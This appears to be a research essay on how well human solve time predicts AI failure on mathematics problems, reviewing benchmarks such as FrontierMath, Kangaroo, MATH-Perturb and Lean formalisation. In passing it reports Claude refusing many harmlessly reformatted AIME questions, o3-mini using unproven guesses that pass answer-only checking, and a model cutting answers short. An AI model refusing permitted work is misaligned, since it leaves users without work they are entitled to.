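Human success rates weren't a much better guide in the later data. Within each level, Torres-Camps and colleagues compared the share of contestants who solved each problem with the models' accuracy on it. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the correlation ranged from −0.54 at level 3 to 0.44 at level 6. They concluded that there was no significant link between what was difficult for children and what was difficult for models, but the 114 problems were split across eight levels, or only about 14 per level. With so few problems, chance alone would typically produce a correlation of nearly 0.3 in either direction, so the analysis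 could easily have missed a moderate link.

### FrontierMath and Hungarian school problems

AI systems also fail some problems that contain no pictures. In early 2025, OpenAI reported that o3-mini solved 20% of FrontierMath with eight tries per problem, and 32% on the first try when it could use Python. David Matolcsi, who won a silver medal at the IMO as a student, then tested the model on problems from KöMaL, a monthly Hungarian contest for school students. In *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, he reported that it solved about 40% of the 5-point problems and very few of the 6-point ones. Matolcsi recalled that in ninth grade he spent about an hour on a typical 5-point problem and almost always solved it.

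One of the problems was about a grasshopper that jumps on the positive integers and lands on each exactly once. Contestants had to determine whether the lengths of its jumps can also include every positive integer exactly once. Four ninth-graders and one eighth-grader solved this in the contest. Matolcsi gave the problem to o3-mini repeatedly, and it gave the wrong answer every time.

The answer is yes, and the grasshopper can do it by repeating a round of four jumps. It first jumps to a number far beyond any it has visited, then makes a jump of the shortest length it hasn't used. Next it jumps even further out, and finally it returns to the smallest number it hasn't visited. If the two distant landing points are far enough out, the long jumps all have new lengths. The grasshopper eventually visits every number and uses every length.

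A mathematician who had contributed to FrontierMath called the problem easy and the method very standard, and said he had used it in his own training material. An obscure technique is therefore unlikely to explain the model's failure. Another commenter later gave the problem to a Gemini model, which reasoned for 20,000 tokens, declared the task impossible and rejected the official solution. Its argument relied on an unjustified claim about how densely the visited numbers must be spaced.

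Matolcsi attributed the contrast mainly to the kind of answer required. FrontierMath answers must be numbers or other expressions that a computer can check, and he had found it surprisingly difficult to write creative contest problems in that format. He suspected that many FrontierMath problems were simpler for an AI than their subject matter suggested. KöMaL requires proofs, so a model can't get credit for a correct guess or for a calculation that happens to work.

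The comparison also mixes two ways of running the model. Epoch AI measured o3-mini at 11% on FrontierMath, about a third of OpenAI's best figure. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, replied to Matolcsi that users could not get the higher performance from the public model. Glazer had read the extremely long working from the high-scoring run and said the model was fairly good at catching its own mistakes in it. Matolcsi had used the ordinary chat interface and made at most a few attempts per problem.

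So the fairer comparison is between 11% on FrontierMath and 40% on the 5-point school problems. That gap is much less surprising, since the model did better on the problems meant for school students. OpenAI's and Epoch AI's results for o3-mini also differ on whether it did worse on harder FrontierMath problems. OpenAI reported a success rate of over 28% on what was then the most difficult tier, nearly as high as on the whole set. Epoch AI ran the model at medium effort and found a much higher success rate on the easiest tier than on the other two.

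### How researchers chose the problems

The IMO problem and the grasshopper problem became examples because the failures were surprising. They show that a strong model can fail a problem that people solve quickly, but not how often this happens. To measure how often, researchers have to choose problems without looking at how models do on them, as Cherian and colleagues did by including every question from five years of contests.

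Some benchmarks deliberately select problems that AI models fail. For its Apex set, MathArena went through major high-school contests from 2025 and kept 12 problems that none of the models it tested could solve. By May 2026, the best model was solving 80% of them, according to *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), MathArena's report on its tests. Some improvement would be expected even without better models, because a model that solves a problem only some of the time may fail during selection and succeed later.

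Removing problems that people find hard can also exaggerate the gap between people and machines. For *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*, Huti, Mackintosh and colleagues (2026) collected picture problems from primary-school exams in Zambia and India, then dropped 34 on which their three adult markers couldn't reach a majority answer. This removes faulty questions, but also some that people find hard. All three markers agreed on 94% of the remaining 701 problems.

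### What newer models still fail

AI systems no longer have a general weakness in ordinary school-contest proofs. The best model released before the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad scored just under 5% on it. GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 olympiad, which is considerably harder than the KöMaL problems that o3-mini failed. Testing a current model on the grasshopper problem would add little, because the solution has been public since early 2025 and may be in the model's training data.

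Picture problems have held out longer. MathArena's report gives these scores on the 168 problems of the 2025 Kangaroo, along with each model's average on contests that ask only for a final answer:

| Model | Kangaroo 2025 | Final-answer contests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 94.9% | 92.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.4% | 85.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 72.3% | 78.3% |

The second column includes the Apex problems, which MathArena chose because earlier models had failed them. Claude Opus 4.6 still did better there than on Kangaroo, a contest for schoolchildren. GPT-5.5 scored 97% on the 2026 AIME, slightly above its Kangaroo score, although people find the AIME much harder. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports that many of the remaining errors occur on problems that a person would solve by manipulating the picture directly. The models may instead translate the picture into words and lose information.

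Even these errors were disappearing by the summer. In June, Doroshenko (2026) recorded in *AI Benchmark Digest* that Claude Opus 4.8 had scored 100% on the Kangaroo for grades 11 and 12 and 96.7% on the one for grades 7 and 8, equivalent to missing one question in thirty.

Problems that depend entirely on the picture were still difficult for AI models at the start of the year. Huti and colleagues tested 45 models, and the best, Gemini 3 Flash, got 78% of the primary-school problems right, where guessing would get 25%. Models were better at counting and comparing sizes than at folding, reflecting and rotating shapes. Huti and colleagues also cite BabyVision, a test of basic visual skills on which the best model scored 49.7% and adults 94.1%.

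Some of these failures begin with misreading a figure. *Seeing Is Solving* tested six models on 376 middle-school problems that can't be solved without the figure, and the best reasoning models got a little over half right. In a closer look at 83 problems, misreading the figure was the main cause of failure for models without built-in reasoning. The cause is less clear in folding and rotation problems, where a solver may see the shape correctly but be unable to work out where its corners end up. Epoch AI suspected this kind of spatial weakness at the IMO, but the evidence here is much stronger.

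The models in these tests are all older than those of autumn 2026, which probably fail less often. If the best current systems still fail in any of these ways, it is most likely on picture puzzles for the youngest children, where the trend with age was most clearly the opposite of human difficulty. For problems stated in words, a short human solve time is now a fairly safe sign that a leading model will succeed, although it may also succeed on problems that take people far longer.

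## Familiarity with known techniques

AI systems can solve problems that take people many hours partly because a trained model doesn't have to repeat some of the work. A mathematician working on an advanced problem may need to learn the background, search for a method, carry it out and check the result. A model that learned the literature in training can skip most of the learning and, if a known theorem settles the problem, most of the searching. Solve time combines all this work, so it doesn't show whether a problem is slow because the theory is hard to learn or because no known method works.

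Daniel Litt told Epoch AI in an interview that finding a construction can take him a few days even when it needs very little cleverness, and that learning or developing a technique takes a lot of effort. He first tried one problem in 2016 and solved it in 2024, using a result that did not exist until 2023. Most of those eight years don't count as solve time, but the example shows how much can depend on coming across the right result.

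### How a theorem shortens a long problem

One example problem is to count the points on the curve y² = x⁵ − x + 1 over the finite field with 3¹⁰, or 59,049, elements. A finite field is a finite set of numbers with its own rules for adding, multiplying and dividing. The points are the pairs (x, y) that satisfy the equation, plus one extra point "at infinity". Mathematicians call curves of this kind hyperelliptic.

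Somebody who doesn't know the right theory might have to try all 59,049 values of x. But a standard theorem, part of the theory that André Weil completed for curves in the 1940s, shows that this curve's point counts over the fields with 3 and 9 elements determine its count over every field with 3ⁿ elements. In the field with 3 elements, x⁵ always equals x, so the right-hand side is 1 and y can be 1 or −1. That gives six pairs, or 7 points including the one at infinity. A similar check for the field with 9 elements gives 15 points.

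According to the theorem, the number of points is 3ⁿ + 1 − Sₙ, where Sₙ is the sum of the nth powers of four complex numbers. The two small counts give S₁ = −3 and S₂ = −5, which determine the four numbers as the roots of T⁴ + 3T³ + 7T² + 9T + 9. Routine algebra then gives S₁₀ = 100, so the curve has 59,049 + 1 − 100 = 58,950 points.

The table compares this problem with a short puzzle that needs no background but has an unusual trick. The times are invented for illustration.

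| Work | Curve, for someone new to the field | Curve, for someone who knows the theorem | Unusual puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning the background | 13 hours | none | none |
| Searching for a method | 6 hours | none | 8 minutes |
| Carrying it out | 40 minutes | 40 minutes | 1 minute |
| Checking | 20 minutes | 20 minutes | 1 minute |
| Total | 20 hours | 1 hour | 10 minutes |

Knowing the theorem cuts the curve problem from 20 hours to one, but reading doesn't make the puzzle faster to solve. With a slope of 0.6, the time-horizon formula puts the odds of success on the curve problem about 63 times lower than on the puzzle. Yet the curve problem could well be easier for a model that knows the theorem.

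The 20-hour figure arguably comes from timing the wrong person, because solve time assumes suitable training and a number theorist might need only the hour. METR found the same gap between engineers who maintained a piece of code and engineers new to it. But suitable training is rare in advanced mathematics. Litt said that perhaps ten people know what the words in some problem statements mean, so a benchmark covering many fields will often need times from people working outside their specialty.

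Within a specialty, familiarity probably saves much less time. Litt doubted that AI tools had raised mathematicians' productivity by more than a percent or two, because searching the literature isn't the main bottleneck in research.

### What mathematicians saw in o3-mini's working

In *Beyond benchmark scores*, Ho, Denain and Glazer (2025) looked at which parts of this work a model could do. They asked fourteen mathematicians to read 29 raw reasoning traces that o3-mini-high had produced on FrontierMath problems. Thirteen of the traces led to a correct answer.

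The mathematicians all agreed that the model was extremely knowledgeable. It could often find the right theorems even when a problem's author had deliberately hidden which technique was needed. On about two thirds of the problems, they gave it at least 3 out of 5 for bringing in relevant results. One wrote that "general knowledge and understanding of the question are not the bottlenecks here". But its recall of details was unreliable, and about three quarters of the pieces contained hallucinations, often misremembered terms and formulas.

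The model also saved time by guessing. In one case it made a correct conjecture from informal reasoning and used it without trying to prove it. This was enough because FrontierMath checks only the final answer. Ho and colleagues found such shortcuts in a substantial minority of the correct solutions. A person who proves each step before answering would take longer, so their solve time would overstate the work needed to get the answer.

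The model also failed some problems through lack of rigour, but the mathematicians thought its biggest weakness was a lack of creativity and depth. One said that it tried a few favourite ideas and made no real progress once they ran out. Another suggested that an eighth-grade olympiad problem that needs a new idea would be harder for AI than counting points on a hyperelliptic curve over a large finite field. Ho and colleagues did not insist that this comparison was literally true, but said that most of the mathematicians had observed the same broad pattern.

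o3-mini often recalled relevant results well but still failed more than half the problems. Knowing the literature helps most when a known result nearly solves the problem, and much less when the solver has to extend or combine results. We can't tell from the sample how common each situation is, because OpenAI supplied only some of the model's working, and o3-mini is now far behind the best systems.

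### When the obvious approach works

A problem can be new and still need only familiar steps. Problem 3 of the 2025 IMO, which Evan Chen rated 25 on the MOHS difficulty scale, concerns functions f from the positive integers to the positive integers such that f(a) divides bᵃ − f(b)^f(a) for all a and b. The task is to find the smallest constant c such that f(n) ≤ cn for every such f and every positive integer n.

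The condition holds for every a and b, so it is natural to substitute particular values. Setting b = a shows that f(a) divides aᵃ. Substituting primes then shows that either f(n) = n for every n, or f(p) = 1 for every odd prime p. In the second case, if an odd prime r divided f(n), setting a = n and b = r would show that r divides rⁿ − 1, which is impossible. So f(n) is always a power of 2. A bound on that power gives f(n) ≤ 4n, and an example that reaches 4n shows that c = 4.

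Epoch AI described this as a problem where doing the obvious thing works. The proofs from Google's and OpenAI's experimental models were minor variations on Chen's reference solution. The models' training data probably didn't include this problem, but it must have included many others that can be solved by substituting primes into a divisibility condition. This may be why Gemini 2.5 Pro could solve the problem on MathArena but failed problem 1, which Chen had rated 20 points easier.

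*Gödel Test* (2025) found something similar with new conjectures in combinatorial optimisation, the study of finding the best choice from a finite set of options. GPT-5 produced nearly correct proofs for three of five easy conjectures. It did well when a single, straightforward line of reasoning was enough, but had much more trouble combining techniques. On one problem it found the algorithm the researchers had in mind but couldn't analyse it correctly.

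### Differences between fields and between models

Litt's experience suggests that familiarity with published results is not enough for models to do well in a field with a large literature. When he asked models to prove a statement in algebraic geometry, they mostly looked for it, or something very close, in the literature and then perhaps added one or two steps of reasoning, whereas in combinatorics they made a real attempt to solve the problem.

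Litt said that models knew more than any person in some subjects but hadn't necessarily learned the techniques that a student with the same knowledge would have. A graduate student who knew as much algebraic geometry as a model could do far more with it. He suspected that models had more training data in areas such as inequalities, where writing code also helps. He called these impressions, and the models he described are well behind those of late 2026. Still, his impressions suggest that knowing a field's results and knowing how to use them should count as separate kinds of familiarity.

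Two models can also approach the same problem differently. Rivin (2026), in *Probing Structural Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models with Algebraic Trapdoors*, gave Gemini and GPT problems about groups of 3 × 3 integer matrices. In one, the solver gets two matrices and a list of primes, some of them enormous, and must decide for each prime whether the matrices generate every 3 × 3 matrix of determinant 1 modulo that prime.

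On one problem, Gemini took about 30 seconds. For the one prime where the answer was no, it recognised that the matrices satisfied the standard relations of the rotation group of an octahedron, a well-known group with 24 elements. GPT reached the same answers in about 14 minutes by solving systems of equations. On another problem, Gemini cited a named theorem and again took about 30 seconds, while GPT worked from first principles for 16 minutes.

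The order was reversed on a set of problems about 2 × 2 matrices, which are simpler. GPT solved them in 7 to 9 minutes and exposed an error in the answer key, while Gemini ran for more than two hours and then crashed. Rivin concluded that Gemini succeeds when a named theorem applies and fails otherwise. A handful of runs is weak evidence for that, especially since a crash may have other causes. But even among the successful runs, the two models' times on the same problem differed by a factor of about 30, depending on whether the model recognised a shortcut.

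### Altering familiar problems

Researchers can test the role of familiarity more directly by changing a known problem so that the usual method no longer works. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) did this with 279 problems from the hardest level of MATH, a set of contest-style problems. Twelve PhD students wrote two new versions of each problem, keeping the wording as close to the original as possible. The simple version can be solved in the same way as the original, while the hard version needs a different approach.

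One original problem asks for the probability that three people, chosen at random from ten around a table, are sitting in consecutive seats. The answer is 1/12. In the hard version, the three give presentations in a set order, and the second presenter must be sitting next to both the first and the third. This happens in a third of the consecutive arrangements, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got this wrong in half of 20 attempts. In 30% of the wrong attempts, it reduced the new condition to the old one and reused the old reasoning.

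All 18 models did worse on the hard versions. Song, Song and colleagues (2026), in *SHAPE of Thinking*, later tested newer open models on 115 of the problems and found drops of a similar size:

| Model | Tested by | Original | Simple version | Hard version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | Huang and colleagues | 94% | 95% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Huang and colleagues | 92% | 91% | 78% |
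| GPT-4o | Huang and colleagues | 67% | 62% | 39% |
| Qwen3-8B | Song and colleagues | 96% | 94% | 84% |
| Qwen3-32B | Song and colleagues | 92% | 90% | 76% |
| Olmo-3-7B | Song and colleagues | 97% | 94% | 76% |

Part of the drop must come from difficulty, because the hard versions were meant to require more advanced skills as well as a different method. Solve time might even account for all of it. With a slope of 0.6, the formula would predict the observed fall in o1-mini's odds of success if the hard versions took people nearly six times as long as the originals. That's possible, since some of the changes rule out checking every case by hand. Without human times, the comparison can't separate the effect of an unfamiliar method from that of a problem that takes longer to solve.

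The errors themselves are better evidence that familiarity matters. Huang and colleagues examined 20 errors by hand and estimated that memorised methods caused about 40% of o1-mini's failures and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. They also showed models the original problem and its solution first. For the larger models, this corrected 24–40% of the errors on hard versions, but it also led models to fail many problems they had previously solved, and most improved by less than 5 points overall. Some of these changes would have happened anyway, because models often give different answers when they repeat a problem.

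Other failures are hard to explain by difficulty. In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025), a model given a version of Fibonacci's rabbit puzzle with "permanently infertile" rabbits changed the phrase to "temporarily infertile" and solved the usual puzzle. When told that another problem was not the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, a model treated the statement as a typo. *EEFSUVA* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 sometimes made the same kind of mistake on olympiad problems, copying the form of the answer from a similar problem they seemed to know.

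Song and colleagues found evidence against reuse as the general explanation. They sorted the steps in each model's working into eleven kinds of strategy, such as splitting into cases or working backwards. In all six models, the mix of strategies changed more on the hard versions than on the simple ones, and this difference appeared from the opening steps. So the models were not simply repeating the method for the original problem. They may still have reused individual steps that no longer applied, and trying more approaches can also mean that a model is stuck.

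### Keeping the method and changing the setting

AI models can also struggle with an unfamiliar problem when the usual method still works. In *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning*, Hao, Zhai and Wan (2025) altered all 1,051 Putnam problems from 1938 to 2024. In some versions they only renamed the variables. In others they changed the setting and the answer but kept the overall plan of the proof.

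Renaming had little effect, but changing the setting lowered o3's score from 51.5% to 38.6% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 78.4% to 63.5%. Stronger models were not noticeably more resistant. The five strongest lost 10 to 12 points more from a change of setting than from the average renaming.

But changing the setting can make the algebra harder. One original problem asks for the best proportions of a buoy made of a cylinder and two equal cones, and the answer is a simple ratio. The altered buoy has only one cone, and the same five-step plan leads to a cubic equation with no simple solution. A person would probably take longer to solve this version too.

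Hao and colleagues also tested hints on altered problems that models had failed after solving the originals. Each hint was the start of an expert's solution. The hints clearly helped when only the names had changed, but had no significant effect when the setting had changed. This suggests that not knowing how to begin was probably not the main obstacle when the setting changed, though the hints stopped at the first equation and may have revealed little of the plan.

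Accuracy can therefore drop on altered problems for several reasons. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) reached the same conclusion about GSM-Symbolic, a test that changes the names and numbers in primary-school word problems. One model's errors seemed to come from arithmetic with larger numbers. For two others, the only explanation the researchers could find was that the models were repeating patterns learned in training.

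Newer models handle superficial changes well. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applied 13 changes of text format to AIME questions and found leading models largely unaffected, apart from Claude, which refused many of the altered questions. Models with downloadable weights did much worse. Models still have more trouble with changes to the mathematics. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, July 2026) reported that altered versions of olympiad-level problems could systematically mislead models including GPT 5.2 and Gemini Pro. Those models are no longer the strongest, and the leading systems of late 2026 may be harder to mislead in this way.

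### Predicting familiarity in advance

It is easy to call a problem familiar after a model has solved it. Epoch AI described the obvious approach to IMO problem 3 after seeing the models' proofs. Rivin attributed Gemini's crash on the 2 × 2 matrices to the lack of a matching theorem, but GPT solved the same problems with four classical methods, so known techniques did apply. Litt similarly said that looking at the finished proof may be the best way to judge a problem's difficulty, but that this makes it tempting to dismiss whatever a model has just proved as easy.

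The altered problems partly answer this objection, because their writers decided which changes would break the usual method before seeing how models did. That prediction held for every model that Huang and colleagues tested. But it depended on experts who already knew the solution, and someone deciding whether to trust a model with an unsolved problem has no known solution to work from.

How closely a problem's text resembles published problems can be measured without a solution, but it can be a poor guide to whether models will fail. In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang and colleagues used a standard text-similarity search to look for the original of each altered problem. The search nearly always ranked the right one first, and did almost as well for the hard versions as for the simple ones. Text similarity would therefore barely have predicted that models would do much worse on the hard versions. A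 useful measure would have to compare methods instead, perhaps by asking experts to name the nearest published problem and judge whether its method carries over.

A model's internal state can also help predict whether it will solve a problem. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) trained simple classifiers to do this using the state before the model began to answer. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the classifier scored 0.85 on MATH and 0.68 on the AIME, a test set of only 30 questions. But the internal state may reflect difficulty as much as familiarity.

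Štefánik and colleagues set up a competition to predict whether a model that has solved a problem will also solve altered versions of it. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. In early trials on one small model, a classifier based on the model's internal state was right 58% of the time, and one based on the model's confidence while working was right 69% of the time. They also planned a method that estimates how much an answer depends on memorised training material, which would come closer to measuring familiarity, but they had not yet reported results for it.

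None of these experiments compares familiarity with human solve time as a predictor of AI failure. To do that, researchers would need to time people on a varied set of problems and have experts rate how far a known method applies to each one, before running any model. They could then check which measure better predicts the models' failures. The current evidence supports familiarity as a reason solve time misleads, but not yet as a replacement for it.

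## The length of a proof or calculation

A model that knows the right method still has to carry it out, and each step is another chance to make a mistake. METR suggested that human time may predict failure well when longer tasks have more steps, all of which must succeed. It suspected that video length was a poor predictor because a question about an hour-long video doesn't necessarily take more steps to answer than one about a short clip. In mathematics, solve time can also be a poor guide to how many steps a solution has, because it includes the time people spend looking for steps as well as carrying them out.

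### How errors accumulate

If a model gets each step right with probability q, its errors are independent, and it never corrects one, then it gets all n steps right with probability qⁿ. Its success rate falls to half when qⁿ = 1/2, which gives n = ln(1/2) / ln(q). At q = 0.99, that is about 69 steps.

If the model also checks its work and corrects nine out of ten errors, the error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.1%. Then q is 0.999, and the chance of success falls to one half at about 693 steps.

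| Steps | q = 0.99 | q = 0.999 | q = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 69 | 50% | 93% | 99% |
| 300 | 5% | 74% | 97% |
| 693 | 0.1% | 50% | 93% |
| 3,000 | almost 0 | 5% | 74% |

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) used this model to argue that short tests understate progress. Increasing accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% raises the success rate by 9 percentage points on a ten-step problem, but by 69 points on a 300-step one.

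Their experiments also showed that the assumption of independent errors can fail. They gave language models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, then supplied words one at a time and asked for a running total. Qwen3-32B was nearly perfect on the first step, but its chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 steps when it answered without reasoning first. Accuracy on later steps dropped further when the researchers filled the earlier conversation with wrong answers. Models trained to reason before answering didn't show this effect.

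In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) tested three reasoning models from 2025 on eight repetitive tasks, including addition, multiplication and reversing a list, using about 200,000 prompts. The formula qⁿ fitted the results poorly. Accuracy tended to stay near 100% up to a certain length and then fall. They suggest that small inaccuracies in how a model picks out the relevant parts of the text it is processing build up, and produce a wrong answer only when their total passes a threshold.

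Even in routine arithmetic, the risk of error depends on how a model sets out the calculation as well as on the number of steps. When Raju and Netrapalli had Gemini 2.5 Flash label each digit with its place in the number, it multiplied more accurately than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did with an ordinary prompt.

### Ord's constant failure rate

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord applied the same reasoning to human time. He proposed that an AI system has the same chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. If t is the human solve time and h is the system's time horizon, the system succeeds with probability 2^(−t/h). The horizon works like the half-life of a radioactive substance, and doubling a task's length squares the probability of success.

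Ord found that this curve fitted METR's software results about as well as the logistic curve, although it has one parameter instead of two. He took this as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts that must all succeed, and that AI agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

Ord changed his mind in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), after a new analysis of METR's data fitted a Weibull curve, which allows the failure rate to change during a task. The chance of success becomes 2^(−(t/h)ᵏ), where the failure rate is constant if k = 1 and falls over time if k is smaller. For AI agents, k was about 0.6. The table compares the three curves for a system with a one-hour horizon, using a slope of 0.6 for the logistic curve.

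| Solve time | Constant failure rate | Weibull, k = 0.6 | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 99% | 94% | 97% |
| 15 minutes | 84% | 74% | 77% |
| 60 minutes | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 20% | 23% |
| 16 hours | 0.002% | 3% | 8% |

The logistic curve fitted METR's data slightly better than the Weibull, but there isn't enough evidence in the data to tell which is right. The choice matters most at the extremes. Ord reports that the solve time at which a system succeeds 99% of the time is one-twentieth as long under the Weibull curve as under the logistic.

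Ord pointed out in 2025 that a falling failure rate could come from a mixture of tasks, some riskier per minute than others, rather than from agents getting better as they work. Suppose a system has a 10-minute horizon on half of all mathematics problems and a 10-hour horizon on the other half, with a constant failure rate on each kind. It would solve 47% of one-hour problems and 38% of four-hour ones. Solve time would look almost useless as a predictor, even though longer problems of either kind are riskier.

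### Why hours and steps come apart

Two mathematics problems can each take a trained person three hours but differ greatly in their number of steps. One might be a calculation with 300 routine steps of 36 seconds each, while the other has a solution of only three steps that each take an hour to find.

A model that gets 99.9% of routine steps right but finds each hard step only half the time would solve the calculation with 300 routine steps 74% of the time and the problem with three hard steps 12.5% of the time. A model that gets 99% of routine steps right and finds each hard step 90% of the time would solve the calculation 5% of the time and the other problem 73% of the time. Human solve time doesn't distinguish the two problems, and the number of steps can't predict which is harder for a model without an estimate of the model's reliability on each kind of step.

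Software widens the gap further, because a program can carry out thousands of operations without an arithmetic slip, and algebra software can do the same for long symbolic calculations. The model may still write the wrong program, but that risk depends much more on how hard the program is to write than on how many operations it performs.

Problem 15 of the 2025 AIME, for example, is to count the triples of positive integers a, b and c, none greater than 3⁶ (729), for which a³ + b³ + c³ is a multiple of 3⁷. Contestants have to do this by hand, which takes some background knowledge and a long analysis of cases. A short program can go through all 531,441 pairs of a and b and look up how many values of c complete each one.

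Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities*, a 2025 review commissioned by xAI, found that Grok 4 got this problem right in only 2 of 100 attempts without such tools. Epoch AI judged the calculation a little too long for the models of the time. It also objected to xAI reporting AIME scores with Python allowed, since the contest is meant to be done by hand. Newer models get nearly every AIME problem right, so they probably don't fail on this one.

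### Models that take the long way

The number of steps also depends on the route a solver takes. Epoch AI's review illustrates this with another 2025 AIME problem, in which the parabola y = x² − 4 rotates by 60 degrees about the origin. The task is to find where the original and rotated curves meet in the lower right quarter of the plane. Leading models wrote out the equation of the rotated parabola, substituted y = x² − 4, and solved the resulting equation:

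3x⁴ + 2√3x³ − 25x² − 6√3x + 40 = 0

A contestant can avoid most of this by noticing that rotating this parabola has the same effect as reflecting it in the line y = −√3x. The required point lies on that line, so its x-coordinate satisfies the quadratic x² + √3x − 4 = 0. All the leading models reliably solved the problem without this shortcut, by doing the longer calculation.

Grok 4 was the first model on MathArena to solve a problem about random lines through a hexagon. The reference solution builds up from triangles to rectangles to the hexagon, but Grok 4 used coordinates and a quadruple integral. Epoch AI thought a person probably wouldn't have time for this method in the contest, though it considered the method more certain to work. The time limit rewards contestants for finding shortcuts. A model that calculates quickly and accurately depends on them less, so a problem that takes people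 a long time if they miss the shortcut may not be especially likely to make a model fail.

Problem 2 of the 2025 IMO fits this pattern. It starts with two intersecting circles, defines several more points from them, and asks for a proof that a certain line is tangent to a certain circle. Such problems can often be reduced to algebra by giving every point coordinates, though the expressions get long. Evan Chen rated problem 2 at 20 on his difficulty scale and problem 1 at 5. Epoch AI called problem 2 a "total grind" and reported that the experimental Google and OpenAI models ground through it. The publicly available models that failed the much easier problem 1 may therefore have had more trouble seeing the right step than carrying out many steps.

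### Long and short puzzles

Puzzles let researchers vary length more precisely. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) tested reasoning models on several puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi and River Crossing. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of discs between pegs without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs has 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present.

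Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the five-disc Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. With ten discs, it typically made about 100 correct moves before its first error, whereas in River Crossing it got only as far as move 4. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that the model had probably seen few larger River Crossing puzzles in training.

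Length did matter within each puzzle. Accuracy fell to almost zero as the puzzles grew, even when the researchers supplied the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi. But the first error sometimes came earlier in a larger puzzle. With ten discs it came at about move 100, and with twelve it came before move 50. If each move carried the same risk of error, adding discs wouldn't make the first error come earlier.

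In a reply titled *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) pointed out that River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, but the tests included such cases and counted them as failures. This is a serious flaw in the results for large puzzles, but it doesn't affect the comparison above, because the three-pair puzzle has a solution.

Lawsen also argued that models cut long answers short. This is probably part of the explanation, since one model wrote that it was stopping to avoid making the answer too long. But most models failed by nine discs, and at Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens per move, an eight-disc solution needs about 2,550 tokens, far below the limit of 64,000. Stopping early also doesn't explain why a model makes a wrong move.

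When Lawsen instead asked for a program that prints the Tower of Hanoi solution for 15 discs, several models succeeded in nearly all of a small number of trials. The solution has 32,767 moves, but the program is only a few lines long. Lawsen concluded that solution length poorly predicts difficulty, since each move in this puzzle follows from a simple rule, while other puzzles require a search.

### When a few steps cause most failures

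Researchers have since made much longer solutions reliable without asking the model for a program. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports a correct solution to the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The system requested each move separately and kept collecting votes on it until one option was far enough ahead. Voting works well when errors are rare and scattered, because a wrong answer is then unlikely to win.

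In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found this approach much less effective on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of n pieces swap places in (n + 1)² − 1 moves. They gave the models the solution method and had them work one move at a time, with voting. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 76% of puzzles with n = 11 (143 moves) but only 16% with n = 12 (168 moves).

If every move were equally risky, the extra 25 moves couldn't explain such a fall. Based on the result for 143 moves, the constant-risk model predicts about 72% success at 168. Pushkin and Abbé found that most moves had almost no errors, but that o4-mini got a few wrong more than half the time. Taking more votes doesn't help on those moves, because the wrong answer usually wins. Letting o4-mini plan eight moves ahead when the votes disagreed raised its success at n = 13 to 76%.

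The difficult moves also differed between models, so a person's solve time would be unlikely to reveal them. Solve time may also fail to reveal the difficulty in a long proof where a model handles 200 steps easily but consistently gets one wrong. Repeating the attempt or counting the steps would then be of little use for predicting whether the model will succeed.

### The length of computer-checked proofs

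Formal proofs provide evidence from advanced mathematics. Researchers can measure the length of a proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, by counting its lines of code. Lean also rejects invalid steps, so a model can find and correct its errors before submitting a proof.

*AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 341 tasks from 24 advanced sources, in fields from algebraic geometry to probability. Experts wrote each theorem's statement in Lean. The models received that statement and the ordinary written proof, and could search Lean's library, test their code and spend up to $200 per task. Of the 341 tasks, 129 were solved by all nine models and 59 by none. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, solved 281.

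Among the tasks that Astra solved, those with longer Astra proofs tended to be solved by fewer models, with a correlation of −0.84 between proof length and the number of models that succeeded. This is one of the strongest relationships between length and failure in the mathematical evidence. However, the lengths come from Astra's own solutions, so nobody could have used them to predict its results in advance, and they leave out the 60 tasks it failed.

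Some tasks contained several gaps, and the model had to fill all of them to succeed. Average success was 66.4% on tasks with one gap and 32.5% on tasks with more. If every gap had an independent 66.4% chance of success, average success on the tasks with more than one gap would be about 18%, given the number of gaps in each. A model that fills one gap in a task therefore seems more likely to fill the others, as we would expect if models differ in ability and some tasks are easier throughout.

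Arnal and colleagues attribute failure mainly to gaps in Lean's library, which lacks definitions and intermediate results that the proofs need. In Astra's successful proofs, this supporting material made up 94% of the relevant code. A theorem with a short proof on paper can still need hundreds of lines in Lean if nobody has formalised the theory behind it. Proof length in this benchmark therefore measures how much the model had to build.

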